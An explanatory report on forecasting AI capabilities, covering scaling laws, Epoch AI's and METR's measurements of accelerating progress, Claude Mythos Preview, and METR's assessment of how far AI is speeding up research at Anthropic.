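Here Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, while A and α are constants for each benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation leads to a formula of the same shape: if Q is p^10, then −log Q is ten times the loss per token, and that loss falls as a power law. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to models of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Their predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 at worst, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. But they fitted the curve only to models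 that already scored at least 5 points above chance, so their method can predict how fast an ability will improve once it has appeared, but not when it will appear.

Forecasters can sometimes get an earlier signal by measuring something other than final answers. Patel and colleagues measured how well models predicted each token of expert-written solutions. This roughly halved their forecast error when they extrapolated over an 18-fold range of training compute.

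*Hinted Scaling Laws* by van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) goes further and forecasts the scores of larger models from small models that score near zero. The researchers gradually make a test easier, for example by showing the model the first part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence its choice of tokens. Small models then get some answers right, and their scores rise smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers fit one S-shaped curve to scores across both compute and help, then use it to predict how a larger model would score without help.

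They tried this on Delphi, a series of open-weight models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 percentage points. The true score was 25.9%, and the prediction from an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

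This is the best evidence so far that an ability can grow below the level a test detects, and that forecasters can predict its appearance. But it has an important gap. The main results leave out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, because a forecast of zero is then trivially right. A forecaster who sees only zeros doesn't know whether the next model will score 0% or 25%, and needs a method that gives few false alarms as well as good estimates. This method also needs worked solutions, so it cannot yet help much with problems nobody has solved.

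Reinforcement learning, the stage that turns a language model into a reasoning model, is harder to forecast than pretraining. In this stage the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time, and fits an S-shaped curve to performance:

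R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting performance, M is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. With stable training methods, the curve from smaller runs closely matched the results when the researchers continued training. Methods had different ceilings, but many details of a method mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. If a developer switches to a method with a higher ceiling, the old curve may therefore no longer predict the model's performance.

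The ceiling is difficult to estimate in advance. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most training runs end long before the curve flattens, and that up to then a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about equally well. The two curves give different forecasts beyond that point because only one of them levels off. Forecasts in mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit, but those in coding and planning were less reliable. Developers are rapidly increasing what they spend on this stage, so a doubling of compute does not cover much future growth.

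*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that the combined score on several tasks is more predictable than many of the individual scores, which vary a great deal from one point in training to the next, especially in small models. A company can therefore forecast a future model's average score more reliably than whether the model will handle one particular job.

### From computing power to dates

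All of these experiments plot ability against model size or training, not time. The same scaling curve can look gradual or sudden to users, depending on how much the developer increases compute between releases.

The experiments also hold fixed much of what developers change from year to year. Chinchilla beat Gopher without any extra compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models became sharply better once people prompted them to work step by step. A curve fitted to models that answered immediately would not have included that improvement. To get a date from a scaling law, a forecaster has to predict separately how fast developers will increase compute and find better methods.

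Even if individual abilities appear suddenly, average performance can rise smoothly if they appear at different amounts of compute, as with the individual tasks in METR's data. The average would jump only if many abilities appeared together, as they did on the four tasks that shared a loss threshold in Du and colleagues' study. Finding out whether this has happened at the frontier requires looking at the models developers have released.

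## Has the frontier sped up since 2024?

Released models have improved faster since 2024 than they did in 2023, at least in mathematics and programming. On the ECI, a general scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, the frontier has risen about twice as fast since developers introduced reasoning models. METR's time horizons used to double every seven months and now seem to double about every four months. It is much harder to tell whether the rate changed once and then settled, is still rising, or will soon fall. All three possibilities fit most of the past data about equally well but lead to very different forecasts for a year ahead.

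### Epoch AI's test

A curve with enough adjustable parameters will fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) judges curves by how well they predict later data that wasn't used in the fit.

The test uses four measures. One is the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. Another is the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from question-by-question results on several mathematics benchmarks, ranging from competition problems to the very hard FrontierMath. The fourth comes from WeirdML V2, a newer version of the set of unusual machine-learning problems. To each measure Epoch AI fitted eight curves, where y is capability and t is time in years:

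| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | a + bt, fitted once to reasoning models and once to the rest | Constant for each group |
| Line with at most one break | a + bt, with a new slope after the break | Changes once, if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
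| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

For the ECI, the researchers fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each one missed the scores of later models. Then they added the next model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until no models were left. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, resembles how a forecaster would revise a forecast after every release. They measured errors at several distances but focused on forecasts made six months ahead, because a much longer distance would have left too few forecasts to check. They also dropped data points one at a time, or a tenth of the days at a time, to see whether this changed which curve did best.

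Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI repeated its analysis with four versions of the data. One contained only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For another, Epoch AI drew straight lines between successive records and weighted every day equally. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, compared with a single line through the data since 2023. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started above the other line and then improved roughly two to three times as fast, so their arrival brought both a jump in capability and a faster rate of improvement. But on each measure, several of the steepening curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI does not claim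 to know the exact rate.

The winning curve relied partly on hindsight, because Epoch AI sorted models into two groups knowing that reasoning models had arrived. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that happened within a few months of each other. Developers were using more reinforcement learning, spending more computing power on each answer, and training models to write out their reasoning. The test can show when progress accelerated, but not how much each change contributed.

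WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. Models on this benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits. Another possible explanation is that the data include only about a year of pre-reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

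### How much faster?

In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI frontier had risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Each figure is the slope of a straight line fitted to the models that set a record for their group, 13 with reasoning and 10 without.

On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other line at 132.6. This initial jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. The steeper slope soon mattered more, because it widened the gap by another 4.7 points in only about seven months.

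An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data to December 2025, found gains of about 15 points a year after the pace changed, against 8 before. It used a different method, fitting one continuous line with a single bend at the date that best fit the data. That date was 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview, although the 90% interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Because the two halves of the line had to meet, any sudden gain had to show up as a steeper slope. The analysis also included models from as early as December 2021, whereas the September update left out everything before 2023 and began its slower line with GPT-4, from March 2023.

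That starting point has a large effect. GPT-4 was well ahead of its time, scoring 126.2 on the ECI. Claude 3 Opus, the next model to set a record, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Non-reasoning models gained 11 points in the following year, ending with GPT-4.5 at 137.6. So the 6 points a year is an average of one nearly flat year and one fast year, and much of the acceleration began in models without reasoning.

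Progress may also have been fast before GPT-4. In the earlier analysis, the frontier rose from 109 in December 2021 to almost 126 with GPT-4, or about 13 points a year. Epoch AI warns that some of the oldest scores are very uncertain, so this is weak evidence, but some of the acceleration in 2024 may have been a return to an earlier pace after a lull. The line with one bend fits better than a straight line in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion, but Epoch AI did not test it against a line with two bends.

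The September data also include a lull. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, set the record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model Epoch AI lists up to mid-August beat it. By then the trend line had reached 164.5. This 2-point gap is well within the normal scatter, and there were similar gaps in 2025. But the slope estimate uses only models that set records, so a long wait for the next record cannot lower it until that record arrives.

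### METR's doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR's first estimate, covered models from 2019 onwards. It reports that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months and that growth might have sped up in 2024. The best models had horizons of around 50 minutes when the paper was published.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the estimate after enlarging the collection of tasks. Over the whole period the doubling time did not change, partly because METR kept the old results for models from before 2023. For recent years it became noticeably shorter:

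| Models released | Doubling time, old collection | Doubling time, new collection | Growth per year, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Doubling times get shorter down each column, so both collections point to an acceleration. The columns differ largely because of the choice of tasks. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Lower early estimates and higher later ones make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. ErnestScribbler's robustness check varied the human times but not the mix of difficulty.

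The 131-day figure is the safest of the recent ones. Its interval, 107 to 161 days, overlaps the old collection's. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure, which is based on fewer models and starts towards the end of the lull after GPT-4. METR's old estimates for models released in the year after GPT-4 never exceeded about 9 minutes, compared with 5 for GPT-4, so a trend that starts in 2024 begins from a low base.

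The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes probably does not explain the acceleration, even though models crossed it during these years. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, those abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons on a logarithmic axis, so METR's chart would show much the same acceleration without the conversion to human time.

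The newest models are the hardest to measure. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, when it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. The collection has only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and the longest takes about 30 hours. METR timed people successfully completing just 5 of these tasks and estimated how long the other 26 would take.

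Suppose all 31 long tasks took exactly 8 hours, and success fell with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. A model with a 16-hour horizon would pass 60% of them, or about 19 tasks. A model with a 32-hour horizon would pass 69%, or about 21. Passing two or three more tasks would therefore double the estimated horizon, and one faulty task or a lucky run could account for much of that difference. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already imprecise at about 12 hours. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

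In the title of METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that, with the longer tasks, some capabilities were still growing exponentially. So the most recent evidence supports continued exponential growth, but the best published estimate of its pace is still a doubling about every four months.

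### Beyond mathematics and programming

All three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming. In both fields a program can check answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have tried to improve their models' performance in them. If the acceleration comes mostly from that kind of training, AI capability averaged over all the work people do would have sped up less.

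There is some evidence on each side. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. It also found that models did much worse when it judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. The November update included tasks that need judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are less able at such work, but they come from a single date, so they can't show whether that ability is improving more slowly.

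*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to models. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026. That growth comparison covers only four months at one company, and the inferred horizons are extrapolations for models beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. Still, the results give forecasters a reason not to simply assume that horizons for ordinary office work double every four months.

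### Three curves, one past

Suppose a model's horizon has risen from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year. Three curves that pass through both points are:

- an exponential that doubles every 4 months;
- an S-curve with a ceiling of 24 hours, h = 24 / (1 + 23e^(−0.2035t)), where t is in months;
- a faster-than-exponential curve on which the first doubling takes 4.43 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

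| Month | S-curve, hours | Exponential, hours | Faster than exponential, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| 20 | 17 | 32 | 52 |
| 24 | 20 | 64 | 170 |

During the first year, the other two curves stay within 9% of the exponential. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the new tasks ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice it, so measurements this imprecise could not distinguish the three curves. A year later, the highest forecast is more than eight times the lowest. Even in month 16, the curves would be difficult to separate, and by then they are close to the limit of what METR's 228 tasks can measure.

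To choose between the curves, a forecaster needs either later measurements or a reason to expect one of them.

### The case for a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's inflection, where growth in hours is fastest, falls on 6 June 2025. If this fit is right, progress was already slowing when the paper came out in February 2026. METR had also looked at S-curves, but placed the inflection far in the future.

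The two groups disagree largely because they measured errors differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so their fit depends almost entirely on the last few models. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about 16 minutes, adds 256 to the total, while a tenfold error on GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, adds less than 1. Their fit had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR's curve was never meant to minimise squared errors in minutes.

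This simple S-curve failed to predict later measurements. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection, and the best models around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 90 to 110 minutes, so the ceiling should be near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last model in the dataset, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, though its interval included 200. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The new collection gives higher results for recent models, so it is fairer to raise the ceiling by 55%, the increase for GPT-5. The resulting 310 minutes is still less than half of the estimate for Opus 4.6 and just below the bottom of its interval.

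Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve, with fitted inflections on 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026 respectively. Ge and colleagues also proved that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflections keeps growing quickly until the last inflection and then levels off. A long exponential record could therefore come from a series of technologies, each replaced by a new one as it levelled off. Extrapolating the record assumes that developers will find another advance as big as reasoning. The researchers don't say whether this will happen, but they call continued exponential growth plausible.

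Limits on computing power could plausibly cause this kind of slowdown. Developers at first used little computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could multiply the amount several times a year. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing power, the amount it uses can grow only as fast as the total.

The two-part model stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026 and levels off afterwards, so the horizons METR published up to May could not be used to choose between them. Both forecasts were too low. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes, a seven-month doubling time gives only about three and a half hours in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. METR's November finding of continued exponential growth is evidence against a plateau beginning in July, at least on tasks that a program can check. A plateau could still come later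 than Ge and colleagues' fit implies. The dates in their model came from 15 data points and more parameters than METR used, but progress could depend on a succession of advances even if those dates are wrong.

### The case for further acceleration

Other researchers expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, explains why many people expect this of METR's measure. Long tasks require planning and noticing and correcting errors. Once a model can do these well enough to handle tasks that take weeks, it may need little more to handle tasks that take months. Each further doubling of the horizon would then require a smaller improvement than the last.

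A reader of Todd's essay objected that a junior programmer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks is not automatically as good as a senior one at planning and leading a project that lasts years. The objection seems right about the largest projects, where the hard part is deciding what to build. It is weaker for long tasks with a clear goal, which METR mostly uses. So the horizon on METR's tasks could grow faster than exponentially without models getting much better at projects where they have to decide what to build.

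The measurements don't yet show a further speed-up. Todd notes that at 50% reliability, Opus 4.6 was slightly above the faster trend since 2024, but well within its error range. At 80% reliability, it was on the trend or slightly below it. He adds that a single model that beats the trend can be a fluke, or can result from an unusually large increase in training compute that the developer cannot repeat.

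The ECI scores in Epoch AI's September update are just as ambiguous, because whether they show a second acceleration depends on where the period is divided. The reasoning frontier rose 12.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro, in October 2025, and 18.2 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5. If the dividing line is moved two months later, to GPT-5.2 Pro, the rates are nearly equal, at 14.8 and 15.0. The scores are also uncertain by two or three points in either direction, which is as much as the frontier gains in about two months.

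The strongest current evidence for a second acceleration comes from inside a developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that if such an acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. The public ECI frontier advanced 1.4 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, which is near the bottom of METR's interval.

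## Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump, and is AI now speeding up AI research?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, but held it back from general release. The model scored far above the trend of its predecessors on Anthropic's own measure. Nobody could tell from the April scores alone whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Later models, several of them unreleased, make a faster trend more likely, at least at Anthropic. How far AI itself is responsible is much less certain, partly because most of the best evidence is confidential.

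### One point above the line

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which combines public benchmarks with internal ones. AECI scores are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Up to Opus 4.6 they lay close to a straight line. To measure how far Mythos Preview had departed from it, Anthropic fitted lines that bend at an earlier model, and tried two models for the bend:

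| Where the line bends | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratios differ so much because a slope is a gain divided by a length of time. Suppose the old trend is 15 points a year and a new model lands 8 points above it. If the line bends two months before the new model, gaining those 8 points in a sixth of a year adds 48 points a year to the slope, making it 4.2 times as steep. If the line bends four and a half months before, the slope is 2.4 times as steep, and if it bends a full year before, only 1.5 times. Anthropic's 1.86 is lower than 2.4, probably because a line from Opus 4.5 also has to pass near Opus 4.6, which was still on the old trend.

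The 4.28 ratio is especially sensitive to the gap between two dates. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio would have been 2.9.

Mythos Preview looks less dramatic if it is treated as a level jump. A slope of 67.4 points a year for 61 days is a gain of about 11 points, which would have taken 8.6 months at the old rate, so the model was six or seven months ahead of the trend. (On Anthropic's chart the two scores look only about 8 points apart, which would put it four months ahead.) Someone who believed in a level jump would have forecast a gain of 16 points over Mythos Preview's score in the next year, while someone who believed in a trend break would have forecast 29 or 67.

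### Anthropic's explanation and the next releases

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advance and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from the AI models of the time. It kept the details secret, though it gave outside reviewers more information, and said it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue. If the gains came from a single human discovery, that would be a good reason to expect a one-time jump in level, because another discovery might not follow two months later.

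Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was on the old trend. This is only weak evidence that the old rate had resumed. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so Opus 4.7 was not the next step after Mythos Preview. Nine days was also far too short for Mythos Preview to have sped up the research behind another model. For customers, the old trend was still the right one to use in April, because the model they could buy was on it.

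The public index shows no obvious jump either. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, when Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at about 162. Fable 5's own score pulls that line slightly towards it, but a model several months ahead of the public trend would still have stood out.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff then investigated Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team did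 not ask to try the unreleased models.

In an assessment published on 5 November, METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The size of the acceleration therefore depends on the curve used to turn test scores into capability, which is a practical example of Lewis's complaint about capability scales.

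The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The 1.4 ratio is more relevant for forecasting the whole market.

Anthropic's unreleased models are the main evidence against a simple jump. Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone could fit a step up at Mythos Preview with no change in the rate of progress, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated ratio of the new rate to the old from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A jump may still have happened alongside the change in rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well. That slope is about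 25 points a year, against 29 without a jump. The two forecasts are only about four points apart after a year, so whether there was a jump, which was the most important question in April, now makes little difference to the forecast.

METR's overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast draws on evidence besides AECI. Not everyone on the team agreed with it. AP (2026) reported it as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's finding is narrower and applies to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the result extends to more complex work.

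METR lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The true acceleration could be higher if AI is closer to automating research than METR thinks. It could be lower if factors other than AI matter more, or if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate look fast. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models have few wrong answers left to improve on.

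### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR, Anthropic said it removed most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. One Anthropic researcher gave METR their favoured explanation for the speed-up, which is described in the public version only as a factor other than AI. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

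In an earlier case, Anthropic's private document also differed from its public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public position in August 2026 was that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

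### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% estimate applies to October 2026 and not the whole year. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although researchers reported early signs of such contributions.

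Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This is close to 2^0.8, the result of crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Even that surprised them, because less than three months earlier the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. They have since shortened their timelines.

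AI could have contributed to the speed-up by making ideas quicker to test. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. But another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). On the public ECI, the 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't accelerate until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, at a different time, so the two doublings don't mean the frontier is moving four times as fast as it originally did. The later acceleration might simply be because Anthropic benefited from large-scale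 reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

This explanation is consistent with the lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers and with METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025. It is hard to weigh against METR's 80% because METR's reasons for that figure are not public. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up, its rate should stay roughly where it is. If AI assistance is driving the acceleration, Anthropic's rate could keep rising as its models improve, and other developers that use AI heavily should speed up too.

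### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than two. Cotra shows why by separating progress into its inputs. The starting point is effective compute, which measures how capable a model is by the computing power that older methods would have needed to train it:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

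Algorithmic efficiency is what researchers improve when they find better ways to train a model. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. Write c for the yearly growth of training compute on that scale and a for the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Progress used to run at c + a. To double it while training compute grows only as before, algorithms must improve at 2(c + a) − c, or c + 2a. Relative to their old rate, this is

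2 + c/a

Algorithms must improve three times as fast as before if training compute used to contribute half of all progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it contributed a third. These two cases give Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs, and assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important:

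rate of algorithmic improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute on its old path, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast only if labour becomes 2.5² times as productive, or about 6.3 times. The same calculation for other estimates of the overall pace gives:

| Overall pace, compared with before | Algorithms must improve | Labour must speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
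| 1.7 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast | 4.2 to 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times as fast | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times as fast | 16 to 25 times |

METR would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3, which would make AI a useful assistant, to 3, which would completely change how research works. Because of this uncertainty, Cotra uses a somewhat wider range of 2 to 3 for algorithms, which implies 4 to 9 for labour.

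Her estimate then rises because ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so it takes more labour every month to keep up the new pace. Suppose research effort used to double every year, through hiring and extra computing power, and this was just enough to keep algorithms improving at a constant rate. At 2.5 times that pace, effort must grow 5.7-fold a year. Hiring and computing power still supply a doubling, so AI has to supply another 2.8-fold. Because effort grows only with the square root of labour, the speed-up from AI must grow eightfold a year. If it began at 6.3, it would have to reach 10.5 after three months. Cotra's rough estimate for today is about 10, though she thinks it could be substantially more or less. In this model, progress would slow if AI assistance stayed only as good as it is now.

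Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, so that they do everything, including thinking and reading, ten times as fast. This is different from giving each researcher ten assistants, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such a speed-up by hiring any number of people.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and each could be wrong:

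- A point on AECI always represents the same multiplication of effective compute. If points have become easier to gain, less has changed in research than the scores suggest.
- Training compute and experiment compute have both grown at their old rates. METR's finding covers only training compute.
- AI caused the acceleration. If better hiring or a human discovery caused part of it, AI's effect on labour is smaller.
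- Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and more of one can always make up for less of the other.

### What the staff report

Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal polls in October, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. But Brinsa reports that they answered with emoji reactions to a Slack message, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a similar staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

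The amount of code merged is a somewhat more objective check. Anthropic says that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to be half the job and the other half became no faster, the square-root formula gives a speed-up of √8, or about 2.8. The true speed-up could be lower, because models tend to write longer programs than people do and some of the extra code is barely useful. It could also be higher, because AI helps with work other than coding. In April, staff had estimated their own speed-up at about 4.

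Anthropic also drew a much more cautious conclusion from that April survey. It estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about a 40-fold speed-up, roughly ten times the fourfold one its staff reported. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, this implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a 12-fold speed-up would make overall progress 1.6 times as fast. In Cotra's model, the same 12-fold speed-up makes progress 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. So even Anthropic's cautious formula gives a figure close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI, but this relies on the large assumption that staff are right about their own productivity.

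### Can the improvement feed on itself?

Better models speed up research, which in turn produces better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more computing power. The answer depends partly on how much the need to run experiments slows progress. AI can cut the time needed to write an experiment from two days to an afternoon, but the experiment may still have to wait for processors.

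Cotra's formula has no ceiling, because enough labour can always compensate for scarce computing power. A slightly different formula does have one:

speed of algorithmic improvement = 4 / (1 + 1/√L)²

Here L is the speed-up of labour, and however large it becomes, algorithms can't improve more than four times as fast as before. Making them improve 2.5 times as fast now takes a 14-fold speed-up of labour, and three times as fast takes a 42-fold speed-up. If the ceiling were two instead of four, Cotra's figure of 2.5 would be impossible.

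Davidson therefore thinks METR's estimate counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. The estimate does not test the more moderate view he finds plausible, that computing power limits the acceleration only once progress reaches several times today's pace. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, so algorithms might improve more slowly if training compute stopped growing. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

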